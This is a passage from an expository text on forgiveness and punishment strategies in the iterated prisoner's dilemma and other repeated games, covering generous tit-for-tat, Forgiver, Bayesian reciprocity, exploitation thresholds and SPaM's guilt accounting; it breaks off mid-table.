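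Only one of the two players needs to forgive to break the cycle. If a generous player with f = 1/3 meets an ordinary tit-for-tat player and both err at a rate of 0.01, the formula for unequal players gives cooperation rates of about 95% for the generous player and 94% for the other. The generous player earns 2.92 per round, slightly less than its partner's 2.97 but far more than the 2.25 it would earn by retaliating every time.

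Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied how forgiving a player should be when it doesn't know whom it will meet. In 1992 they simulated evolution among 100 rules with randomly chosen p and q. Szabó and Fáth describe a similar simulation with 225 rules, whose values of p and q are evenly spaced between 0.01 and 0.99. All rules start equally common, and in each generation a rule's share of the population grows or shrinks according to its average payoff against the others.

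Rules close to constant defection took over the simulation first, because they exploited the most forgiving rules. Once the forgiving rules had disappeared, the defectors had only each other to play and earned little more than 1 per round. The few remaining rules close to tit-for-tat, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, did better by cooperating among themselves, and they displaced the defectors. With the defectors gone, more forgiving rules did better. A rule with q = 0.08 took over, followed by rules with q at 0.15, 0.22, 0.29 and finally 0.36. The rise stopped near 1/3, which with these payoffs is also about the highest forgiveness rate that gives a patient opponent no reason to defect.

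### Tit for two tats and win-stay lose-shift

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared three responses to noise: generosity; contrition, where a player accepts punishment for its own mistake without hitting back; and a rule called win-stay lose-shift. They found generous tit-for-tat highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Among players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more effectively.

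A simpler way to be lenient is tit for two tats, which defects only if the opponent defected in both of the last two rounds. A single mistake then provokes no retaliation. If one player errs twice in a row, the other retaliates once and both go back to cooperating. However, the rule is predictable, which makes it exploitable. An opponent that defects every other round is never punished, so it averages 4 per round while tit for two tats averages 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat with f = 1/3 would hold the same opponent to 3, because the opponent cannot know which defections will go unpunished.

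Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last action if its own last payoff was high (5 or 3) and switches if it was low (1 or 0). In the prisoner's dilemma, it therefore cooperates after both players chose the same action and defects after they chose different ones. When both players use it and A defects by mistake, A gets 5 and defects again, while B gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating in the next round.

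This repair is certain, whereas that of generous tit-for-tat depends on chance, but it lowers payoffs more. The mistake reduces the two players' combined payoff by 1 and the round of mutual defection reduces it by 4, for a total loss of 5. Two generous players with f = 1/3 lose a combined 3 on average. At an error rate of 0.01, each player in a win-stay lose-shift pair would earn about 2.95 per round, compared with 2.97 in the generous pair.

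Win-stay lose-shift also does badly against an opponent that always defects, because the payoff of 1 for mutual defection makes it switch back to cooperating, so it cooperates in half of all rounds. The defector then averages 3, as much as it could have earned through steady mutual cooperation, while win-stay lose-shift averages 0.5. Its success therefore depends on the payoffs. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) uses a version of the dilemma in which cooperating means paying a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. There, a population using win-stay lose-shift can keep out every other strategy if b is more than twice c and errors are sufficiently rare.

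### Forgiver and games in which players take turns

All of this assumes that the players choose at the same time. People who do each other favours usually take turns, and so do vampire bats that share food. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, traced what one mistake does in both kinds of game and found that a rule which recovers in one may fail in the other. One of the rules was Firm But Fair, which defects only if the opponent defected after the player itself had cooperated. Later authors call it Forgiver. The table adds generous tit-for-tat to Neill's three cases:

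| Strategy used by both players | After one mistake, choosing at the same time | After one mistake, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The players alternate in defecting | Both defect constantly |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperation returns after one round of mutual defection | A cycle of six moves, two of them cooperative |
| Forgiver | The players alternate in defecting | Cooperation returns after one retaliation |
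| Generous tit-for-tat | (1 − f)/f further defections on average | (1 − f)/f further defections on average |

Forgiver's results differ because the erring player's latest move, when it is punished, depends on whether the players take turns or choose at the same time. If they take turns, that move was the accidental defection, so the player accepts the retaliation and cooperates. If they choose at the same time, the player has already gone back to cooperating in the round in which the other retaliates, so it is exploited and retaliates in turn.

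Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested how well this rule competes when players take turns. They included every deterministic strategy that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out, 26 in all. Cooperating cost a player 1 and gave the other 3, each move had a 5% chance of coming out wrong, and each game lasted 100 rounds. They calculated the expected payoff for every pairing:

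| Strategy paired with a copy of itself | Payoff per player over 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 190.0 |
| Forgiver | 174.8 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 106.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 104.5 |
| Always defect | 10.0 |

Zagorsky and colleagues then let the strategies compete, starting from 10,000 random mixtures, with more successful strategies becoming more common. In 77% of cases the population settled on a cooperative mixture in which Forgiver made up 82.6%. Grim, which cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects forever, won in 18% of cases, and constant defection won in 5%.

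The outcome depended heavily on how much cooperation was worth. With a benefit of 5, populations led by Forgiver emerged in 93% of cases. With a benefit of 2 the figure was 33%, and Grim won more often. A constant defector exploits Forgiver on every second move, since Forgiver tries to cooperate again after each retaliation. Zagorsky and colleagues derived the condition under which this is not profitable enough for defectors to invade a population of Forgivers in a very long game:

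b/c > (2 + ε − ε²) / (1 − 2ε)

At an error rate of 5%, the benefit must be at least about 2.3 times the cost.

Forgiver also succeeded partly because none of the competitors chosen could randomize. Even among these 26 strategies, Forgiver was not the best reply to itself. Tit-for-tat earned 178.1 against it, more than the 174.8 a second Forgiver would have earned. Tit-for-tat stayed rare because it does so badly against copies of itself. Park and colleagues later allowed strategies to use any probability of cooperating after each combination of the two players' last moves. They proved that when players take turns and sometimes err, no deterministic strategy of this kind can sustain full cooperation in a Nash equilibrium. The strategies that can all forgive at random. They range from generous tit-for-tat to a version of Forgiver that never tolerates being exploited but cooperates with a certain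 probability after mutual defection. In Park and colleagues' simulations, with a benefit three times the cost and an error rate of 2%, that probability was about two thirds.

Neill searched among strategies with longer memories and found a family called Firm Pavlov. These strategies recover from mistakes when playing their own copies, resist constant defectors and exploit unconditional cooperators. When players take turns, none of tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and Firm But Fair does all three.

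### Judging whether a defection was intended

None of these rules distinguishes accidental defections from deliberate ones. Generous tit-for-tat forgives an opponent that has cooperated for 100 rounds as often as one that has never cooperated. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) presents a strategy called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which does take the opponent's record into account.

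In each round, the Bayesian Reciprocator chooses the action that maximizes

own payoff + B × other player's payoff

where B is its current estimate of the probability that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, this means cooperating whenever B exceeds c/b. B starts at 0.5, so with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 the strategy begins by cooperating. After every move it updates B by Bayes' rule, comparing how likely each type of player would have been to make that move, with the chance of error included.

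Suppose, as a simplified case, that the opponent is either a reciprocator that intends to cooperate or a player that always intends to defect, and that 5% of moves are mistakes. If the opponent defects in the first round, B, the probability that it is a reciprocator, falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the Bayesian Reciprocator stops cooperating. If the opponent cooperates twice and then defects, B is still 0.95, because a reciprocator making one mistake is much more likely than a constant defector making two. The Bayesian Reciprocator therefore forgives the defection, and no cycle of retaliation begins.

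The strategy also estimates what the opponent believes about it. This matters in cycles of retaliation, where a defection can be a response to an earlier one. If Alice defects after Bob does, the strategy gives her defection much less weight as evidence of selfishness than if Bob had cooperated. Tit-for-tat defects in response to Alice's defection in both cases, so it retaliates even when she was punishing Bob.

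Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the Bayesian Reciprocator with older strategies by simulating evolution in populations of 100 players. The competitors were constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, Forgiver and a strategy designed for extortion. The researchers varied the error rate, the length of the games and the ratio of benefit to cost, and tested both simultaneous and alternating moves.

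Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperation prevailed only when errors were rare, games were long and benefits were high. Under those conditions, win-stay lose-shift was the most common strategy when players moved simultaneously, and Forgiver was the most common when they took turns. Otherwise constant defection won, and the older cooperative strategies failed completely at error rates above 0.1. When the Bayesian Reciprocator was added, it became the most common strategy under most of the conditions tested, using the same settings in both kinds of game. It still outcompeted the others at two to three times the error rate at which the older strategies failed. Constant defection still won when games were very short or errors were very frequent.

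The comparison favours the Bayesian Reciprocator in some respects. Its initial beliefs covered exactly the types of player in the competition, and it updated them using the true error rate. A player in an unfamiliar setting would have to guess both. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also fixed generous tit-for-tat's forgiveness rate at 0.66, the best value for a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, so a version adjusted to each condition might have lasted longer.

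The method also assumes that both players have seen the same events. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this assumption in a different setting, where players met only once but could watch each other's dealings with third parties. Cooperation survived when players carried out the wrong action more than 20% of the time, but it collapsed when they misperceived about 7.5% of what they saw. Both sides can see a wrong action, but after a misperception they hold different records of what happened, and each can consider its own retaliation justified.

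## Forgiving Generalized Tit-for-Tat: how it works and how it can be exploited

Forgiving Generalized Tit-for-Tat extends generous tit-for-tat from the prisoner's dilemma to any two-player game. It is the Godfather strategy, except that it punishes a deviation with probability 1 − f instead of always. This shortens cycles of mutual punishment, but it also weakens the threat. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a patient opponent can profit from the leader's forgiveness once f exceeds 1/3.

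### The rule

Before the game starts, the leader picks a target outcome and a punishment in the same way as Godfather, and also a forgiveness rate f. It then chooses its actions as follows:

1. In the first round, it plays its part of the target outcome.
2. If the follower complied in the previous round, the leader plays its part again.
3. If the follower deviated in the previous round, the leader plays its part anyway with probability f and punishes with probability 1 − f.

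With f = 0 the rule is Godfather, and with f = 1 the leader never punishes. The leader makes a separate random draw after each deviation and keeps no record of earlier ones.

The follower therefore enters each round having either complied or deviated in the last one. If it has a fixed response to each case, it ends up always complying, always deviating or alternating. No more complicated plan earns a higher average payoff. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) cites the general result that, against a strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last action, there is always a best response that depends only on the player's own last action.

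### What defection earns in the prisoner's dilemma

An opponent that always defects gets 5 when the leader forgives and 1 when the leader punishes, so its average is 5f + (1 − f), or 1 + 4f. An opponent that alternates gets 5 whenever it defects, because the leader cooperates in response to its previous cooperation. When it cooperates, it gets 3 if the leader forgives and 0 if the leader punishes, so its average is (5 + 3f)/2. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3.

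The leader's averages are 1 − f against constant defection and (5 − 2f)/2 against alternation. In each cell of the table, the opponent's average comes first:

| Forgiveness rate f | Opponent alternates | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50, 2.50 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.80, 2.30 | 1.80, 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 3.00, 2.17 | 2.33, 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3.25, 2.00 | 3.00, 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 3.40, 1.90 | 3.40, 0.40 |
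| 0.8 | 3.70, 1.70 | 4.20, 0.20 |

These figures are calculated from the payoff table, not taken from experiments. Alternation earns more than cooperation once f exceeds 1/3, and it is the best way to exploit the leader until f reaches 0.6. Above that, constant defection earns more.

The leader can lose a lot even when its opponent gains nothing. At f = 0.3, an opponent that alternates earns only 0.05 less per round than one that cooperates, but the leader loses 0.8. An opponent that is careless, or slow to notice small differences, might well alternate. Since a forgiveness rate of 0.1 already repairs most of the damage from rare errors, a leader has little reason to set the rate close to the limit.

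A follower that discounts the future is easier to tempt. A single defection gains it 2 at once and costs it an expected 3(1 − f) one round later, so the threat works only if

f < 1 − 2/(3γ)

For Littman and Stone's learners, with γ at 0.9, the limit is about 0.26 instead of 1/3. Forgiveness also makes the threat harder for Q1 to learn. Without forgiveness, steady cooperation is worth 0.7 more than defecting once and then returning to cooperation. At f = 0.2, the difference shrinks to 0.16, and the payoff for returning to cooperation varies randomly.

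Forgiving Q1 would not even benefit the leader, because in the prisoner's dilemma forgiveness helps the leader only if its opponent retaliates. Q1 accepts punishment without retaliating, so there is no cycle to break. A leader that punishes Q1 after it has returned to cooperation gets 5 instead of 3. If Q1 defects by accident in 5% of rounds and otherwise cooperates, the leader averages 2.95 with no forgiveness, 2.93 at f = 0.2 and 2.85 at f = 1.

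### The limit on safe forgiveness

The limit of 1/3 is a special case of a published formula. As before, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, and T and S are the defector's and the cooperator's payoffs when the players choose differently. P is the payoff for mutual defection. A patient opponent has no reason to defect as long as f is no higher than the smaller of

1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

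The expression on the left is the limit on f that rules out alternation, in which the opponent gains T − R when it defects and loses an expected (1 − f)(R − S) when it returns to cooperation. The expression on the right is the limit that rules out constant defection, which earns fT + (1 − f)P. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2. The limit for alternation is the lower one whenever T − P is larger than R − S, as it is here.

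In *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), Núñez Rodríguez and Neves credit the formula to Molander and note that Nowak and Sigmund later rediscovered it. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves studied a population in which more successful kinds of player become more common. It has three kinds: constant defectors, players close to tit-for-tat who sometimes make the wrong move, and generous players with a forgiveness rate f.

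For payoffs such as 5, 3, 1 and 0, Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that the generous players can take over the whole population if f is below a certain threshold. According to their payoff formulas, this threshold is 1/3 when errors are very rare. If f is somewhat above the threshold, constant defectors can still die out, but players close to tit-for-tat survive alongside the generous ones. When a player close to tit-for-tat defects by mistake, the generous player forgives so often that the mistake is profitable on average.

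The two expressions are equal in games that Lesigang and colleagues call additive, where each player's action changes both payoffs by fixed amounts, whatever the other player does. The version of the dilemma in which cooperating costs c and gives the other player b is additive, and both expressions equal 1 − c/b. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the limit is 2/3. Constant cooperation earns 2, constant defection earns 3f, and alternation earns halfway between them, so alternating never beats the better of the two constant choices.

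*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reaches the same condition from the opponent's perspective. The opponent gains by cooperating more often only against a player whose degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b. A forgiving leader that always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability f after defection, has a degree of reciprocity of 1 − f.

The reasoning carries over to other games. Let v be the follower's payoff at the target outcome, d its highest payoff from deviating while the leader plays its part, w its payoff for complying while the leader punishes, and s its security level. If d is larger than v, forgiveness is safe against a patient follower as long as f is no higher than either

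1 − (d − v)/(v − w) or (v − s)/(d − s)

If d is no larger than v, as in assurance and deadlock, deviating gains nothing and any forgiveness rate is safe. In chicken, the limit on the forgiveness rate is 2/3, because a defector gains only 0.5 and then risks losing 1.5.

No forgiveness rate is safe in Stone and Littman's example with three columns, where a player already gains by alternating against Godfather. In that example, v is 3, d is 4 and w is about 2.57, so the first expression is negative.

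### The effect on a learner without memory

These limits assume a follower that can connect its deviations to the punishments. Q0 cannot. It only compares the average payoffs of its two actions, which depend on the fraction p of rounds in which the leader cooperates. Against Godfather, p is close to 0 while Q0 keeps defecting. Against a forgiving leader it is about f, which changes the apparent advantage of defecting:

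| Game | Apparent advantage of defecting for a defecting Q0 | Effect of forgiveness | Highest safe f against a patient follower that understands the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 + f | Makes defection more attractive at any f | 1/3 |
| Assurance | 1 − 2f | Draws Q0 back to cooperation if f exceeds 1/2 | 1 |
| Chicken | f − 1/2 | Makes defection permanent if f exceeds 1/2 | 2/3 |

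This is again calculated from the payoff tables and describes averages, so a run of lucky or unlucky draws can push a real learner the other way for a while. Exploration also moves the threshold slightly. A defecting Q0 that explores in 10% of rounds cooperates in 5%, so the leader cooperates a little more often than f, and the threshold in assurance and chicken falls from 0.5 to about 0.47.

In the assurance game, forgiveness prevents the mutual defection that Godfather and Q0 got stuck in. If the leader cooperates in more than half of rounds, cooperating earns Q0 more than defecting. Q0 then cooperates more often, and the leader responds by doing the same. Since nobody can exploit forgiveness in this game, the leader may as well set f to 1.

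In the prisoner's dilemma, forgiveness makes Q0 less likely to switch from defecting to cooperating. Its average payoff from constant defection rises from 1 to 1 + 4f, so its estimate for defecting falls less during punishment and is less likely to drop below its old estimate for cooperating. The leader's average payoff against constant defection falls from 1 to 1 − f.

Forgiveness is riskier in Chicken. Godfather succeeded there because Q0's best reply to a defecting leader is to cooperate. A leader that forgives more than half of all deviations removes that pressure, so a Q0 that has settled into defection has no reason to leave it. Q0 need not settle there, however. If it has been earning 3 per round, it has a high estimate for cooperating, and constant defection earns only 1 + 2.5f, which stays below 3 until the forgiveness rate f reaches 0.8. A rate between 1/2 and 2/3 is therefore safe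 against a patient follower that understands the threat but may fail against one that doesn't.

### Generous strategies that fix how payoffs relate

Some strategies can hold the two players' average payoffs in a fixed relation, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson discovered these strategies, known as zero-determinant strategies. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, describe a family of relations that a leader can enforce in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma:

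κ − (leader's payoff) = χ [κ − (follower's payoff)]

Here χ is at least 1, and κ is a reference payoff between P and R. If κ is P and χ is greater than 1, the leader is extortionate and takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. If κ is R, the leader is generous and falls χ points short of the payoff for mutual cooperation for every point the follower does. The follower then does best by cooperating fully. It cannot earn more than R, because the leader would also have to, and the two players cannot both earn more than R. Tit-for-tat has χ = 1, so it enforces equal payoffs.

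In the additive version of the dilemma, the forgiving rule is a generous strategy of this kind. Since the leader defects only after a fraction 1 − f of the follower's defections,

χ = [b − c(1 − f)] / [b(1 − f) − c]

With b = 3 and c = 1, χ is 1 without forgiveness, about 1.24 at f = 0.1, 2.33 at f = 1/3 and 5 at f = 1/2. The leader's share of the damage from defection therefore rises slowly at first and then steeply.

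At the limit of f = 2/3, the leader bears all of the loss from the follower's defections. The follower gets the payoff for mutual cooperation whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer cooperating or defecting. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows the same for generous tit-for-tat and for delayed versions that react to what the opponent did several rounds earlier.

Equalizers are strategies that make an opponent's payoff independent of its behaviour. In Lesigang and colleagues' classification, they are equilibria that support every available action, whereas a generous strategy below the limit supports only full cooperation. Lesigang and colleagues simulated players who imitate successful strategies in an additive game with three actions: full cooperation, a less demanding and less helpful form of cooperation, and defection. Equilibria that support fewer actions were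 more likely to emerge and tended to last longer, which is another reason for a leader to stay below the limit.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the game is no longer additive, and the forgiving rule does not hold the two players' payoffs to a fixed relation. At f = 0.25, an alternating opponent falls 0.125 short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, while the leader falls 0.75 short, six times as much. A constant defector falls 1 short and the leader 2.25. Dimou and McAvoy illustrate the same difference with random mixtures of tit-for-tat and constant defection, which enforce an exact relation between the payoffs in an additive game but allow a region of payoffs in this one.

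To fix the relation here, the leader has to take its own last action into account too. A condition that Dimou and McAvoy quote from earlier work makes it possible to calculate a suitable rule. For χ = 2, one solution is:

| Last round | Probability that the leader cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 |
| Leader cooperated, follower defected | 1/8 |
| Leader defected, follower cooperated | 1 |
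| Both defected | 1/4 |

This leader is less forgiving when the follower defected against cooperation, which earned the follower 5, than when it defected during a punishment, which earned it 1. An alternating opponent averages about 2.69 and a constant defector about 1.89. In both cases the leader falls short of 3 by exactly twice as much as the follower does. The simple forgiving rule treats the two kinds of defection alike, so f has to be low enough to deter the more profitable one.

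A longer memory would not let the leader enforce more payoff relations. Dimou and McAvoy proved that if any strategy can enforce a given relation, so can one that depends only on the previous round, provided it can take into account the probabilities it used to choose its move in that round. They also proved that no strategy can enforce equal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma if the players discount future payoffs. Tit-for-tat's guarantee of equal payoffs therefore holds only in the limit of an endless game without discounting.

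### A leader that withholds rewards

A leader can also randomize in the opposite direction: it always responds to defection by defecting, but only sometimes rewards cooperation. Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019) analysed such a leader in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*. The leader announces its probabilities, the follower moves, and the leader then responds. If the follower cooperates, the leader cooperates just often enough to leave the follower better off than under mutual defection.

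In one set of payoffs they use, T = 1.75, R = 1, P = 0.5 and S = 0. If the leader answers cooperation with cooperation 60% of the time, the follower averages 0.6 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting, so it cooperates. The leader then averages 1.3. The two players' combined payoff is 1.9, slightly less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

The leader would earn more in any one round by breaking its promise and defecting every time, so the follower must be able to punish it. Babajanyan and colleagues suppose that the follower defects for χ rounds after each broken promise (this χ is a length of punishment, unrelated to the ratio above). Breaking the promise does not pay if

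χ > (T − L)/(L − P)

where L is the leader's average when it keeps its word. With the numbers above, χ must exceed about 0.56. A fair leader that always rewards cooperation has L = 1, and the follower needs χ above 1.5 to hold it to its promise. The unfair arrangement is more stable because the leader has more to lose. Punishing is also cheaper for the follower, which gives up 0.1 per round of it while the leader gives up 0.8.

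If followers always understood the leader's probabilities and never made mistakes, a self-interested leader would have no reason to forgive and some reason to withhold rewards. But the more rewards the leader withholds, the less the follower gains from cooperating, and Babajanyan and colleagues expect a nearly indifferent follower to become apathetic. Forgiving almost up to the limit leaves the follower just as indifferent, but also lowers the leader's own payoff.

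### Opponents that model the leader

Q-learning finds a profitable pattern slowly, and only if its states can represent that pattern. A learner that models its opponent can find one much faster. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) presents such a learner, LoE-AIM, for opponents whose next action depends only on the last k rounds.

LoE-AIM records what the opponent does after each history of k rounds. For histories it has not yet seen, it assumes that the opponent will do whatever is best for the learner. It computes the plan with the highest payoff under this model, follows it, and corrects the model when the opponent does something unexpected. The optimistic assumption makes it try new histories until either its model of the opponent is accurate enough or it can no longer reach new ones.

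Chakraborty and Stone tested it against two versions of Godfather that remember more than one round. Godfather-lenient plays its part of the target outcome if the opponent complied at least once in the last k rounds. Godfather-strict punishes if the opponent deviated even once in those rounds. They used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, set k to 3 and averaged the results over 10 random starting histories.

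LoE-AIM learned to cooperate with Godfather-strict after about 55 rounds and then got 3 per round. Against Godfather-lenient, it took only about 10 rounds to learn a better strategy of defecting twice, cooperating once and repeating. This earns LoE-AIM 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.67, and Godfather-lenient never punishes it. The leader gets 1, 1 and 3, an average of 1.67, which is less than the 2 it could guarantee itself by always defecting.

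In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather-lenient with k = 2 is the same strategy as tit for two tats. A larger k makes it easier to exploit, because an opponent can defect in all but one of every k rounds. A leader that forgives at random does not let a fixed number of defections go unpunished. If f is below the limit, even an opponent with a perfect model of the leader does best by cooperating, but if f is above it, a good model helps the opponent find the best way to exploit the leader.

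Chakraborty and Stone made a version of LoE-AIM for opponents that randomize, which estimates probabilities from observed frequencies. It recomputes its plan when an estimate has changed by more than 0.1 for a history it has visited at least 20 times. They tested this version against learning algorithms, but not against a leader that forgives at random. Such a leader would be simple to model, because the only unknown in the prisoner's dilemma is f.

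### Does it help to hide or vary the forgiveness rate?

Even if the leader keeps f secret, the opponent can estimate it by defecting occasionally and counting how often the leader forgives. If f is 0.4, the estimate's standard error is about 0.11 after 20 defections and 0.05 after 100.

Testing the leader this way, with a single defection followed by a return to cooperation, changes the opponent's total payoff by an expected 3f − 1, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The opponent loses 1 point per test if the leader never forgives. It loses an average of 0.1 at f = 0.3 and gains an average of 0.2 at f = 0.4. Secrecy is therefore least useful to exploitable leaders, which need it most, because their opponents gain points by testing them.

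An opponent may also learn about a leader from earlier encounters. Chakraborty and Stone extended LoE-AIM for opponents drawn repeatedly from the same population. The extended version spends 20 rounds learning about a new opponent, compares it with stored models and uses the best match for the next 80 rounds. If many copies of a leader share the same f, an opponent can use what it learns about f from one copy against the others.

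Varying f at random from round to round makes no difference, because a leader that draws a new rate for every deviation, with an average of 0.3, still forgives each deviation with probability 0.3. Variation between leaders can deter exploitation until the opponent learns which kind of leader it faces. Suppose half of all leaders never forgive and the other half forgive with probability 0.6. An opponent that cannot tell them apart expects 2.95 per round from alternating and is better off cooperating. Once it has identified a forgiving leader, it can earn 3.4 per round by alternating.

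Some experimental evidence for mixing comes from a related problem. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) designed L-TFT, a version of tit-for-tat for agents whose behaviour changes as they learn. L-TFT cannot directly observe whether its opponent is trying to cooperate, so it runs a statistical test on the opponent's actions. If the test rejects the hypothesis that the opponent is cooperating, L-TFT punishes for one episode of 20 rounds. A cutoff q sets how strong the evidence must be before L-TFT punishes, with 0.95 being lenient and 0.55 strict.

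One exploiter simulates L-TFT's test for an assumed value of q. It acts selfishly when it predicts the test will not detect this, and cooperates otherwise. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, the lenient L-TFT and an exploiter that assumed the right cutoff eventually settled on cooperation. Over the first 4,000 rounds, however, the exploiter averaged −0.98 and L-TFT averaged −1.41.

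The choice of cutoff is then a game in itself. Against a strict L-TFT, the same exploiter averaged only −1.81. But two strict L-TFT agents averaged −1.28 and −1.20 against each other, worse than the −1.11 that two lenient ones each averaged. In the only equilibrium that Clifton and Riché found for their table of average payoffs, the leader's designer picks the lenient test with probability 0.88 and the strict test otherwise, while the opponent's designer picks a strict L-TFT with probability 0.88 and the exploiter otherwise. A small chance of meeting a strict leader is enough to make exploiting no better than cooperating. The exact probabilities mean little because the payoffs have standard errors of up to 0.1. The designers also choose only once, before play begins, so a patient opponent could still find out which leader it faces.

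A leader can forgive more mistakes if its leniency depends on the opponent's record. Suppose it always forgives a defection if the opponent cooperated in the previous 19 rounds, and otherwise always punishes. If the opponent defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, the leader forgives about 83% of these mistakes, whereas a leader with f = 1/3 forgives a third. An opponent can still exploit this rule by defecting once every 20 rounds, but the possible loss is small and known in advance: the leader's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.85, while the opponent's rises from 3 to 3.1.

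A leader could also punish less often but for longer. If it responds to a deviation with m rounds of defection, and does not count the opponent's moves in those rounds as new deviations, each round lowers the opponent's payoff by 2. Defection is then unprofitable as long as f is at most 1 − 1/m, which is 1/2 for two rounds and 2/3 for three. At these limits, the expected punishment per deviation is one round. The leader forgives more mistakes, but each mistake it punishes lowers payoffs by more.

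Finally, leniency can depend on what the opponent gained. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) describes leaders that track the opponent's guilt. When an opponent deviates, its guilt is set to its payoff minus its payoff at the target outcome, plus 0.1, or to zero if the result is negative. The leader punishes while guilt is above zero, and each round of punishment lowers guilt by the amount the opponent loses relative to the target.

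In Crandall's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6 and mutual defection pays each 0.2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. An opponent that defects against a cooperating leader acquires a guilt of 0.5. If it cooperates in the next round while the leader defects, it gets 0 and clears its guilt. If it keeps defecting, clearing the guilt takes two rounds at 0.2 each. An opponent that alternates therefore averages 0.5 and a constant defector averages 0.47, both less than the 0.6 from steady cooperation. In his version of the assurance game, deviating from mutual cooperation lowers the opponent's payoff from 1 to 0.75, so it creates no guilt and the leader does not punish it.

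## SPaM: punishing no more than the deviation gained

The guilt account that Crandall used in 2014 comes from an algorithm called SPaM (Social and Payoff Maximizing). Crandall and Goodrich designed SPaM to lead and follow at the same time (*Learning to Teach and Follow in Repeated Games*, 2005). It punishes an opponent until the opponent has lost slightly more than it gained by deviating, and it accepts punishment for its own deviations. They designed it in response to a stronger version of Godfather, whose punishments lasted a fixed number of rounds.

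### Godfather++ and the length of a punishment

Stone and Littman's three-column example showed that Godfather's single round of punishment does not always deter deviation. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) showed how to compute equilibrium strategies for any repeated game between two players who care about their average payoffs. Burkov and Chaib-draa add that these strategies remain in equilibrium even after a deviation, and that an equally efficient method for three or more players is unlikely to exist. Crandall and Goodrich call the resulting leader Godfather++.

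A player's advantage is its payoff minus its security level. Godfather++ picks the target outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' advantages. If the opponent deviates, Godfather++ holds it to its security level for the next n rounds, where n depends only on the payoffs of the stage game. As before, let v be the follower's payoff at the target outcome, d its highest payoff from deviating and s its security level. Deviating is unprofitable if

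n(v − s) > d − v

In the example with three columns, the follower gains 1 by deviating and loses about 0.29 in each round of punishment, so n must be at least 4.

Crandall and Goodrich object that a long punishment is hard to learn from. A learner that remembers only the last round cannot connect the fourth round of punishment to the deviation that caused it. By then it may have complied several times and received a low payoff each time. Littman and Stone acknowledge that the punishment length n may be larger than necessary. Crandall and Goodrich also point out that Godfather++ ignores its own payoff when it punishes and has no way to get both players to the same step when the target is a sequence of pairs.

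SPaM at least partly addresses these three problems. It shares two other limitations with Godfather++: a game may have several equally good targets, and the algorithm must know all the payoffs and see every action correctly.

### The guilt account

SPaM uses the same target as Godfather++. When the target is a sequence, SPaM stays on the current step until both players have played it, so a mistake does not leave them at different points in the sequence.

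SPaM keeps an account of guilt for each player, including itself. Both accounts start at zero, and a player is guilty while its account is above zero. In the table, G is the player's guilt before the round, r its payoff in the round and v its average payoff at the target. The small positive amount δ ensures that a deviator loses more than it gained.

| What the player does | Its guilt after the round |
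|---|---|
| Complies while guiltless | 0 |
| Deviates while both players are guiltless | r − v + δ, or 0 if this is negative |
| Deviates while guiltless against a guilty opponent | 0 |
| Complies while guilty, and the opponent also plays its part of the target | 0 |
| Complies while guilty, and the opponent does not play its part | G + r − v, or 0 if this is negative |
| Deviates while guilty | G + r − v, but at least δ |

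A deviation that leaves the player at least δ worse off than at the target creates no guilt, so SPaM doesn't punish it. A guilty player can reduce its guilt by accepting low payoffs, but it must comply at least once to clear its guilt completely.

In the fourth case, SPaM pardons the opponent. Because SPaM occasionally explores or makes a mistake, it sometimes plays its part of the target even though the opponent is guilty. If the opponent complied in the same round, a later punishment might look like a response to complying, so SPaM clears the opponent's guilt. Crandall and Goodrich note that these pardons could make deviation profitable in a small set of games.

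### One defection and its repayment

Suppose two SPaM players are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and player A defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | Player A | Player B | Payoffs | A's guilt afterwards | B's guilt afterwards |
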